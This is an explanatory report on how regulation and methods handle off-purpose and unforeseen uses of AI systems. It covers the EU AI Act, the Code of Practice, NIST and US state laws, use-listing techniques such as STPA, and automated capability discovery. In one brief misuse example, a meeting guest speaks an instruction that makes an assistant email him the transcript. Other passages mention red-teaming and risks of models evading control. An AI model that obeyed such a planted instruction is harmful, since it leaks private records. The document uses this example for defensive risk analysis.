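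Paragraph 10 restates the definition of intended purpose and adds that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside it. Under paragraph 11, developers should clearly describe the use they intend, including what the system can do. If they intend the system for several contexts, they should describe those too, so that authorities can see whether any is high-risk.

Under paragraph 12, if a developer presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat its intended purpose as including those uses, and the system will be high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples, marketing or general presentation promote it. The limits have to be clear, concrete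 and coherent across all the materials.

The table applies this approach and the rules in Article 25 to the freight company, which does the same thing in every row.

| Illustration: what the tool's developer publishes | Is CV screening part of the intended purpose? | Who has the developer's duties? | Must the original developer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general assistant, with recruitment clearly excluded in every document | no | the freight company | no |
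| A translation tool, with no mention of recruitment | no | the freight company | yes |
| A general assistant "for any task", with no exclusions | yes | the original developer | it holds the duties itself |
| A general assistant whose terms exclude recruitment and whose website shows it ranking CVs | yes | the original developer | it holds the duties itself |

In the last two rows, the freight company still has an owner's duties. It must manage the risks of how it uses the system, for instance by telling applicants about the AI and assigning a competent person to oversee it.

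The draft's use of foreseeability does not fit well with the Act's definitions. Article 3(13) treats a foreseeable use outside a system's intended purpose as misuse, but paragraph 12 of the draft treats a foreseeable high-risk use of a broadly advertised system as part of that purpose. Ranking CVs can therefore count as either, and a developer may be treated as having "intended" a use it never wanted.

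An evaluator can reconcile the two by applying them in order. The first step is to work out what the developer's materials cover, treating an unlimited claim as covering everything it would naturally include. Any foreseeable use outside that coverage is misuse. On this reading, foreseeability alone never makes a use an intended purpose, because the developer must also have presented the system broadly and failed to limit it. That seems a fair reading of Article 3(12), since "for any task" does describe an intended use, even if imprecisely. OpenAI's description of its agents as "built to handle everything" would count as a broad presentation, so its other materials would have to limit that claim consistently.

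Worse, the approach rewards a developer for disowning a use. The duty to assess misuse applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so a developer that excludes recruitment thoroughly has no duty under Article 9 to study it. Paragraphs 10 to 12 do not change this, even if the developer learns from its own records that thousands of recruiters are ignoring the exclusion. They also do not require the assistant to refuse when somebody uploads a stack of CVs.

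If every foreseeable use counted as intended, the high-risk rules would cover almost every chatbot, and the distinction between purpose and misuse would disappear. Under the draft, a developer can avoid the duties by excluding a use, but it must then give up the sales that come from advertising that use. The draft is better at keeping marketing honest than at getting systems tested.

Consultation on the guidelines closed in July 2026, and on 20 November Legal 500 reported that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Even a final version would not bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

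### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In a recital, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards and late arrangements for national supervision. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

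Article 25 therefore cannot give the freight company a developer's duties under the high-risk rules until December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are also exempt from those rules unless someone later makes a significant change to their design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, from 2 December 2027, certain owners of Annex III systems must also assess how their use of a system would affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until January.

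From 2 December 2026, the European Union's amended Article 5 bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies even to systems that are not high-risk. A developer can break it without intending the system to produce such output if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, nobody needs to modify the system significantly to get it, and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

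For image generators, this comes close to a duty to test for misuse. Under a recital in the official EU text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently less likely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A developer can hardly demonstrate this without trying those ways itself. Such tests are legally risky because producing abuse images may itself be a crime. The recitals allow for red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, but only where a defence under national law covers it. An evaluator should take legal advice before starting.

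### A list of dangers for the most capable models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products people build on them. It classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way for developers of these models to comply with the Act. Its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

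The chapter starts from harms. Under Commitment 2, developers must always examine four risks, whether or not they forbid the uses involved: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

The four risks are a minimum. Measure 2.1 also requires developers to list further risks under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). They draw on research, incidents and near misses, what people have done with the model or similar ones, and information from the EU's AI Office. They then consider the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic. The possible sources in the appendix include inappropriate use, such as giving a model tasks that don't match its abilities, so the rules at least mention careless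 misuse.

The next step will exclude most everyday misuse. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model. Discrimination is among the examples developers are to draw on when compiling the list. But a much weaker model could also rank CVs unfairly, so the freight company's recruiter probably doesn't present a systemic risk. If the assistant's developer has also excluded recruitment, neither the high-risk rules nor the Code requires anyone except the freight company to study how the ranking affects applicants.

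Under Commitment 3, developers analyse each systemic risk by gathering outside information, evaluating the model, working out how the harm could happen, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring after release. Measure 3.2 requires the evaluations to include open-ended testing, in which testers have no fixed list of tasks and look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

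Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing only to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning one that the developer has already identified. A developer could comply by probing freely for new routes to a cyberattack without ever looking for a useful medical application or a new form of fraud. The search may still widen, because developers use what they learn about a model, including from monitoring after release, to update the list of risks.

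The European Commission's appendix on testing does address purpose and use. Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. They must also match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the tools it will have in planned products or that similar models have in known products. A developer that plans to sell a model with a web browser and a code editor would not meet this requirement if it tested the model's hacking ability without them. The appendix suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It also requires qualified outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the developer searched properly and found nobody.

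The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but European Parliament Research notes that a company that follows the Code is not. Authorities also depend heavily on what developers tell them. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

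### What American texts ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. Under an item called Map 1.1, organisations should understand and document a system's intended purposes, its potentially beneficial uses and the settings in which they expect it to operate. They should also record who the users are, what good or harm the uses may do, and their own assumptions. The item applies to both narrow and general systems. Its mention of beneficial uses is unusual, since most of the rules on unintended uses concern harm. The freight company could follow Map 1.1 by writing down exactly what it wants the ranking for and whom it affects, but the framework does not require it to.

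NIST's later guidance is more specific and much narrower. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) covers deliberate misuse of large general models to harm public safety or national security. This includes weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who didn't consent. The guidance concerns only the risk a model adds to what already exists, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

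The U.S. AI Safety Institute says in a footnote that many smaller, specialised models can also be misused, but that the document doesn't cover them or accidental harm. It therefore excludes a transcription model used for surveillance, and a general model that invents a sentence a careless user relies on. The institute also says the available methods are at an early stage, and recommends that organisations work together on better evidence.

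The text is a second public draft from January 2025, and its standing soon weakened. That same month, President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and in June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anyone relying on the text should cite it as a draft and check whether NIST has replaced it.

Two states require some assessment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, along with summaries of their risk assessments.

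SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A developer must state the model's intended uses, but the law requires it to anticipate other uses only if they could pose a catastrophic risk.

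New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish how they manage the most severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Faster reporting may help evaluators learn about misuse that nobody predicted, but neither law would require a developer to assess the use of its system to rank CVs.

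### Medicines outside their approved use

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for stated conditions and patients, based on evidence from trials. Doctors may then prescribe it "off-label", for an illness or age group that the approval doesn't cover, if they judge that it will help. Manufacturers may not promote such uses, but they may answer doctors' questions and share certain scientific findings about them. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, for whom the FDA had not approved it.

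The FDA's rules and the Commission's draft both hold a company responsible for a use it advertises, even if the label or terms omit that use. But under a rule the FDA amended in 2021, a manufacturer isn't considered to intend an unapproved use solely because it knows that doctors prescribe the drug that way. The Commission's draft gives more weight to whether a use is foreseeable, at least where the developer has presented its system as suitable for everything.

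The AI Act gives users far less freedom than doctors have. An owner of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, and an owner who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. The difference makes sense because a doctor has a licence and years of training and can watch how her patient reacts, while the freight company's recruiter may have no training in judging an AI ranking and will never meet the 370 applicants he didn't read about. The doctor also starts from a drug that has passed trials for at least one use, whereas no regulator has approved the general assistant for anything.

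When the law lets a manufacturer stay silent about an off-label use, and its drug already sells well for that use, the manufacturer may have little reason to pay for a trial that could turn out badly. An AI developer that has carefully excluded recruitment from its assistant's intended uses may likewise have little reason to test how well the assistant ranks CVs, even though it would be best placed to do so.

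## Listing possible uses before release

A developer that wants to study off-purpose uses first needs a list of them. NIST asks organisations to record potentially beneficial uses in Map 1.1 of its framework, but doesn't explain how to find them there. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding them, which was revised in 2023. The procedure was written with catastrophes in mind, but most of it works just as well for an ordinary product like the meeting assistant.

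### From a stated purpose to a list

The developer lists both good and bad uses, beginning with beneficial ones that it might want to pursue itself, such as live captions for deaf employees. Barrett and colleagues suggest brainstorming, reading about what people do with other AI systems, and finding out how competitors use similar ones.

The team next lists uses that customers might attempt but the developer doesn't plan to support. For example, a doctors' surgery that bought the assistant for staff meetings might try it in consultations. A team that looked only for malicious uses could miss this one, because the doctor just wants better notes. Barrett and colleagues point out that such a use can raise the risk of the whole system if it is more sensitive than the original use, even when the original seems harmless.

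The third list consists of misuse cases, an idea from cybersecurity. A misuse case describes one way an outside attacker or an ordinary user could cause harm with a system, on purpose or by accident. Barrett and colleagues list deliberate and accidental harms together partly because one safeguard often deals with both. For instance, a program that accepts only certain kinds of input will stop some attacks and some typing errors.

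For each misuse case, the team records whether someone is attacking the system or using it to attack somebody else. A meeting guest attacks the assistant if he reads out an instruction that makes it email him the transcript. An employer who uses it to search secret recordings for union organisers is attacking other people. It helps to write down who the person is, what access they have, what they do and who gets hurt, because "surveillance" alone gives a tester little to try.

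Published catalogues of attacks can supply further entries, and so can asking what a system could do in reverse. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers showed that language technology could detect fake product reviews, but the same method could also write them. The meeting assistant works out who said each sentence, so a manager could also use it to collect everything one person has said in a year of meetings.

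Barrett and colleagues want product, operations, user-experience, policy and ethics staff to work on all the lists, with security staff joining for misuse cases and marketing and sales staff for beneficial uses. Researchers and people outside the company are optional. Making them optional is a weakness, because sales staff know what customers ask for but may never have had their own words used against them in a disciplinary hearing. Smith and colleagues recommend considering conversations with the people most likely to be harmed by a system before deciding what to build, or at least reading the research about them. For the meeting assistant, that means talking to employees as well as the managers who buy it.

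The developer should look for beneficial uses at least during planning and design, and for misuse cases at every major stage until it retires the system. It should review the lists at chosen milestones or within a year of the last review, whichever comes first. An update that gives the assistant access to email, for example, would be a good reason to review them again.

Finally, the developer includes the results in its risk assessment. It adds misuse cases to its existing risk register and, where necessary, separately assesses beneficial uses that people might plausibly attempt.

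The procedure specifies whom to invite and when, but it relies heavily on what the participants can imagine. Standard forms may help a little. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, had teams complete one of three prominent impact-assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot that was either general-purpose or designed to interview job candidates. It concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms. However, people filling in a form still start from the system and think forwards, and some uses are easier to find by working backwards.

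### Working backwards from losses

The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. The analysis begins by identifying what people could lose. It treats safety as control of the whole system, including its human operators, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains STPA's four steps and adapts them to AI.

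In the first step, the analyst lists losses, then the hazards that could lead to them, and identifies what the developer can influence. With the meeting assistant, one loss might be that an employee loses her job over something she never said. The hazard is that a disciplinary panel relies on an unchecked summary. The developer can influence the assistant and the instructions it gives to managers, but not the employment courts.

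The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Each controller, whether a person, organisation or program, takes actions and receives feedback. Here the manager approves summaries and receives as feedback whatever the assistant shows her about their quality.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each action could become unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities: somebody may fail to take the action, take it in a way that causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time, or do it for too long or too short a time. For example, the manager might never check the summary, approve one with a missing "not", check it only after the panel has met, or stop reading after the first page.

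The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, summaries might look the same before and after checking, so the panel assumes that somebody has checked them. The developer can turn this into a requirement, such as a visible mark on every unchecked summary. The analysis also identifies putting the summary in a disciplinary file as an off-purpose use, which people at a brainstorming session might not have thought of as a "use".

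Rismani and colleagues tried the method on a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators for storyboards. They concluded that its steps can be applied to AI, with adjustments for systems that are opaque, act on their own or produce complex output. They were reporting on their own use of the method and did not compare it with another. The work also took time. The lead researcher met specialists monthly for eight months to study the insulin doser, and ran eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the image generators.

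Mylius cites a less labor-intensive example from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Knowing at the start about the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is an impressive result for the effort, although Google was judging in hindsight, and keeping a service running is easier than predicting what strangers will do with it. Mylius also applied STPA to the safeguards around an AI agent and found causes of failure that less structured methods might miss. He says the leading AI companies mention workshops and internal discussions in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

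STPA complements Barrett and colleagues' lists but can't replace them, because an analyst who starts by listing losses has no reason to think of the deaf employee's captions and will miss any misuse that leads to a loss nobody listed.

### Asking a language model for ideas

A language model can propose users, purposes and harms in seconds. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) presented an early tool of this kind. It takes a description of an AI system's planned deployment and generates examples of harm to different groups of people. They evaluated the tool by interviewing responsible AI researchers.

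*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on the same idea, which sits beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. The tool shows news reports of related incidents and generates a tree of uses, the people each use affects and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit every branch. In one scenario, a teacher building a writing tutor deletes the suggestion that teachers will lose their jobs and adds that checking the tutor's feedback may take longer than marking the essays herself.

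Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each person first spent up to ten minutes alone listing harms from an email summariser. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a toxic-comment detector, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide based on existing methods. Finally, they worked alone again on an article summariser. After using Farsight, people were better at identifying harms by themselves, and they found it more useful than the guide. Seven raters scored the 989 harms collected in the study for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. But four of the raters were among the paper's authors, and none took part as a specialist in a field such as education or as someone the systems would affect. The raters could therefore judge whether a harm sounded likely and severe, but were less able to notice one that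 everybody had missed.

Newer tools rely more on records of past problems. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents and controversies by comparing both the wording of its description and features such as its technology, field and users. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. Simple text matching found a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

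GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, preferred RiskLens's suggestion to the text-matching one in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. But Tang and colleagues had trained the matching software on relevance scores from GPT-4o, which may explain some of this success. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no control group, so a second attempt without the tool might also have raised their ratings. Participants also noticed gaps in how RiskLens compared products, and the researchers added 13 features in response, including existing safeguards and the vulnerable groups at risk.

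RiskLens can't suggest a use that has never caused a reported problem, and it isn't designed to find good uses. ExploreGen, another tool Tang and colleagues mention, is closer to what a developer needs for the first two lists because it generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU AI Act.

The most informative test compared teams with and without AI help. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people. Teams listed the benefits and risks of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys, along with ways to reduce the risks. Outside raters with a background in law or AI engineering scored the lists.

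For the chatbot, teams with AI help produced 242 entries, 48% more than the 163 from teams without it. Most of the difference came from benefits (68 against 29) and remedies (78 against 54), while the number of risks differed less (96 against 80). Raters found the AI-assisted risks more plausible and more severe, but no more novel or specific to the chatbot. The teams' own risks tended to concern society and the long term, whereas the AI mostly suggested failures of the model.

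For kidney allocation, the paper's text reports 22% more entries with AI, but its counts, 138 with AI and 98 without, give a difference of 41%. Only four of the extra entries were risks. Quality scores also improved much less than they did for the chatbot. All these comparisons involve two or three teams on each side, so one unusually talkative team could have changed the totals.

Govers and colleagues found that teams mostly turned to the AI when they were stuck or running out of time, and one participant admitted that people then became less critical of its suggestions. Teams listing uses should probably write down their own ideas first, as many of the participants preferred. The model can then help group the entries and suggest missing ones while the team still has time to debate them.

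*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* instead trained open models on news reports of AI harms, because experts may overlook social and cultural effects. It judged the output on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, but a list can do well on all four and still omit the use that causes the most trouble. The tests of Farsight, RiskLens and the brainstorming assistant have the same limitation, since none compared the suggestions with what people later did with a product. A developer could make that comparison by saving its list on the day of release and checking it against actual uses a year later.

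### Which uses to study first

A good list will be too long to study in full. One way to rank the entries is by expected harm, which is the number of uses in a year, times the chance that one use causes harm, times the severity of that harm. The table ranks ten off-purpose uses of the meeting assistant. All the numbers are invented, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The number of uses covers all customers for one year.
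- A use causes harm only if somebody ends up worse off than they would have been without the assistant. An error that a human note-taker would also have made doesn't count.
- Severity follows the five grades in Barrett and colleagues' guidance, which they adapted from NIST. The illustration gives negligible harm 1 point, minor harm 10, significant harm that doesn't threaten life 100, death or a life-threatening injury 1,000, and several such harms at once 10,000.
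- Each use has one typical severity, harms to different people simply add up, and benefits don't cancel them out.

| Illustration: off-purpose use | Uses per year | Chance of harm per use | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating employees by how much they speak | 6,000 | 1 in 50 | 100 | 12,000 |
| Putting an unchecked summary in a disciplinary file | 2,000 | 1 in 40 | 100 | 5,000 |
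| Summarising meetings held in Welsh | 100,000 | 1 in 25 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Writing clinical notes | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Searching secret recordings for union organisers | 30 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Taking notes in job interviews | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Keeping the record of a court hearing | 400 | 1 in 50 | 100 | 800 |
| Recording safety briefings on a noisy factory floor | 6,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
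| Live captions for a deaf employee | 15,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 150 |
| Measuring a patient's pauses in speech therapy | 200 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 20 |

Rating employees by how much they speak ranks first. Quiet people would lose pay rises or jobs even if the assistant counted every word correctly, so a more accurate speech model wouldn't solve the problem. Searching for union organisers is far more likely to hurt someone each time it happens, but it ranks fifth because so few employers do it.

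The order depends heavily on guesses. If clinical notes caused serious harm once in 1,000 consultations instead of once in 10,000, their score would rise to 20,000, putting them first. They would also come first if each grade of severity were worth a hundred times the one below it instead of ten, and Welsh meetings would then fall from third to eighth. A developer should vary each guess within a believable range before trusting the ranking. Where the order depends on a single number, as it does for clinical notes, finding out more about that number may be the best use of the first week.

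A total also doesn't show who is harmed. The 4,000 small harms in the Welsh meetings all fall on speakers of one language, which might be a reason to study that use before some others with higher scores.

Some entries can't go in the table because nobody can put a sensible number on them. Barrett and colleagues warn against ignoring such cases, especially when the harm could be catastrophic, and against considering only the most likely scenarios. These entries belong on a separate list for discussion, since leaving them blank in the table would amount to scoring them zero.

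Beneficial uses need a separate ranking, which a developer can make with the same calculation by replacing harms with benefits. Live captions rank ninth for expected harm, so a developer that used only this table would put off studying them for a long time, even though they might let a deaf employee take part in every meeting she attends.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

Even a careful team will miss some uses. A method biologists use to count fish can help roughly estimate how many. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and see what share is marked. If 60% are, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

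Two teams can do the same with uses, provided that they start from the same product description and don't talk to each other. Suppose the first team finds 24 uses and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20 uses, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the uses there are, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. Written as one formula, with *n₁* and *n₂* for the lengths of the two lists and *m* for the overlap, the estimate is

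*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m* = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

Together the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different uses, so about eight are missing. Because the lists are short, chance also affects this estimate. Even if the method's assumptions hold, a standard calculation gives a range of 32 to about 48 for the total.

The teams also have to agree on when two entries count as the same. One team may have written "medical notes" and the other "letters from a doctor to a specialist". If a stricter matching rule reduces the overlap from 12 to 10, the estimated total rises to 48, of which the teams have found 34. The teams should settle the matching rules before seeing how they affect the estimate.

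A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the uses one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. Teams that think alike find the same obvious uses and miss the same obscure ones, so their lists overlap more than they should and the estimate comes out too low.

Suppose there are 60 uses, 30 obvious and 30 obscure. Each team finds 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, which makes 21 + 3 = 24. On average, they will have 30 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7 obvious uses and 30 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3 obscure ones in common, or 15 altogether. The formula gives 24 × 24 / 15, which is about 38. The teams have found 33 uses between them, so they will think they are missing about five when they are actually missing 27.

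Two teams of engineers from the same office are likely to make this mistake, and so are two teams that ask the same language model for ideas. It would be better to recruit people with different jobs and backgrounds, and to use a language model only after both teams have handed in their lists.

Teams can also be too different. If security staff list only misuse and sales staff list only beneficial uses, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Each team should therefore include a mix of people and look for both kinds of use. Teams more often think too much alike, which makes the estimate too low, so a developer should usually treat it as a minimum. A developer that has found 32 uses has good reason to keep looking if the estimate is 40, and should not stop just because the estimate is 33.

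The method can't count uses that depend on an ability nobody knows the system has. Suppose the assistant's speech model could detect early signs of an illness in someone's voice. An insurer might want that, but neither team would list it, because neither has any reason to think it possible. Such uses would appear on neither list, so the estimate would be 40 whether there were none of them or a hundred. Having more teams read the same product description wouldn't help, because somebody has to try the system to discover these abilities.

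## Exploring abilities that no fixed test looks for

People discover many of a system's unplanned abilities only by trying something the developer never tried. Users often do this after release. Evaluators can try to find these abilities before users do through open-ended testing. They can also use what they know about a model's strengths to predict how well it will do on tasks nobody has given it yet.

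### Abilities that came to light after release

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", to the arithmetic problems they gave to a version of GPT-3. The model and problems stayed the same, but the share of correct answers rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step school problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

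Tests at the time usually asked for the answer straight away, because a bare number is easy to mark. That format left the model no room to write out its working. A larger test in the same format would only have measured the model's score of about 18% more precisely. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning unprompted, so this trick is no longer needed, but any test with a fixed way of asking can miss an ability in the same way.

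In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons about images, and ChatGPT users found that it could often work out where a photo was taken. TechSpot reported that people gave it restaurant menus and selfies and told it to play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope for Vacation* (2025) warned that a stalker could do the same with someone's holiday pictures. OpenAI replied that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful in areas such as accessibility and research.

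PetaPixel's claim that users "stumbled across" ChatGPT's ability to locate photos is only partly right. According to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, one of OpenAI's own launch examples seems to have started the craze. The older GPT-4o could also locate photos. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an earlier model that accepted images, reported tests of whether it could name the city in a picture and mentioned the risk to privacy.

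OpenAI therefore knew about the ability in general, but it published little about what the new model could do with it. Tech Edition (2025) noted that the safety report for o3 and the smaller o4-mini did not mention location search. OpenAI may still have tested it. The report most likely left it out because safety reports follow a list of recognised dangers, and finding a café from a photo of its menu was not on the list. The 2023 tests could not show how well the new model would perform, because the older model only had to name the city and could not crop and enlarge parts of a picture as it reasoned.

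Once people had noticed the ability, it was fairly easy to measure. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who often need to locate images, gave 25 travel photos to 20 models and compared their answers with those of Google Lens, an image-search tool. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse. The best was o4-mini-high, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which covers Bellingcat's repeat of the test with newer models two months later. Researchers then compared 25 models on four sets of photos in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025).

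Bellingcat's result is less alarming than the first reports, since anyone could already use Google Lens. It took only about two months to produce, and the hard part was realising that the ability deserved a test.

### One model invents tests for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to automate that part. In their method, one language model (the proposer) invents tasks, and another (the subject) attempts them. The same model can play both roles. The proposer works with "task families", each of which is a short program containing two related tasks, instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answers. The search runs as follows:

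1. The software keeps an archive of task families, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!".
2. It shows the proposer some families from the archive, along with whether the subject succeeded at them, and asks for a new one that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.
3. The proposer drafts a family, sees how the subject does on it, and revises it up to five times to correct errors and adjust the difficulty.
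4. The software finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the software discards it.
5. The subject attempts the tasks repeatedly, writing out its reasoning. Code marks the answers that have one correct solution, and GPT-4o marks the rest. The subject passes if at least 60% of its attempts succeed.
6. The family joins the archive, whether the subject passed or failed, and the next round begins.

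Each discovery goes back into the archive, so the proposer keeps receiving a record of what it has already covered and has to propose something different. Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models, then used software to cluster similar families.

| Proposer | Subject | Families kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B, a small open model | 1,395 | 27 |
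| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

GPT-4o's tests of itself fell into clusters ranging from recipes and legal drafting to music. It passed every family in the legal cluster but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics. One simple task asked it to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each family kept, so a small company could afford to try the method on its own product.

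Lu and colleagues then used an online survey to have people with experience of language models check a sample. The respondents judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marks largely agreed with GPT-4o's, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the proportion of GPT-4o's passes that people also passed with the proportion of people's passes that GPT-4o also passed. It would be 1 if the two always agreed.

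GPT-4o's marks were slightly generous overall and agreed least with people's marks on tasks that people rated very difficult. The success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder when people did the marking, but hardly changed when GPT-4o did. This disagreement matters because an evaluator looking for unexpected abilities cares most about difficult tasks.

Some of the published successes are also doubtful. In one, GPT-4o was asked to identify a solid that looks from the side like a rectangle with a triangle on top. It answered that this was a square pyramid, which looks like a triangle from the side. In another, it solved a variant of Einstein's riddle that Lu and colleagues call new and could not find online. But the version in their appendix is almost word for word the same as a puzzle that *Life International* magazine printed in 1962, so the model may have memorized the answer. An evaluator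 who uses this method should treat its successes as tentative and check the important ones by hand.

### What an automatic search misses

Exploration can find only the abilities that the proposer's tasks test. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed tasks for GPT-4o, it covered many of the same areas as GPT-4o had when proposing tasks for itself, but it also asked for both biological systems inspired by quantum physics and languages for imaginary species. GPT-4o was the model being tested in both runs, so the difference came from the proposer. Lu and colleagues sensibly recommend using several proposers, although models trained on similar text may well overlook the same things.

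Running the same proposer again helps less. Lu and colleagues ran the search from three random starting points for 500 rounds each and found much the same range of tasks every time. They see this as a sign that the method is stable. It also means the runs share blind spots, so their overlap isn't a reliable way to estimate how much they missed.

GPT-4o classified tasks as interesting or not in all three experiments, even when another model proposed them. A speech therapist might care a great deal whether a meeting assistant can time a patient's pauses to a tenth of a second, but a language model could easily reject that task as too similar to other transcription tasks.

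The experiments also used only text, with a single question and answer, and the proposer's programs could not use the internet. This search therefore could not have found that o3 could work out where photographs were taken, or whether the assistant's speech model can detect an illness in someone's voice. Testing the speech model would require recordings of people whose diagnosis is already known, which a proposer can suggest collecting but can't invent.

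After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the tasks GPT-4o proposed still counted as new. Lu and colleagues conclude that the search had not fully uncovered the model's abilities. That is probably true, but the 20% figure is weak evidence for it, because a new task need not involve a new ability. For example, writing riddles about gravity and about magnetism probably draws on the same skill.

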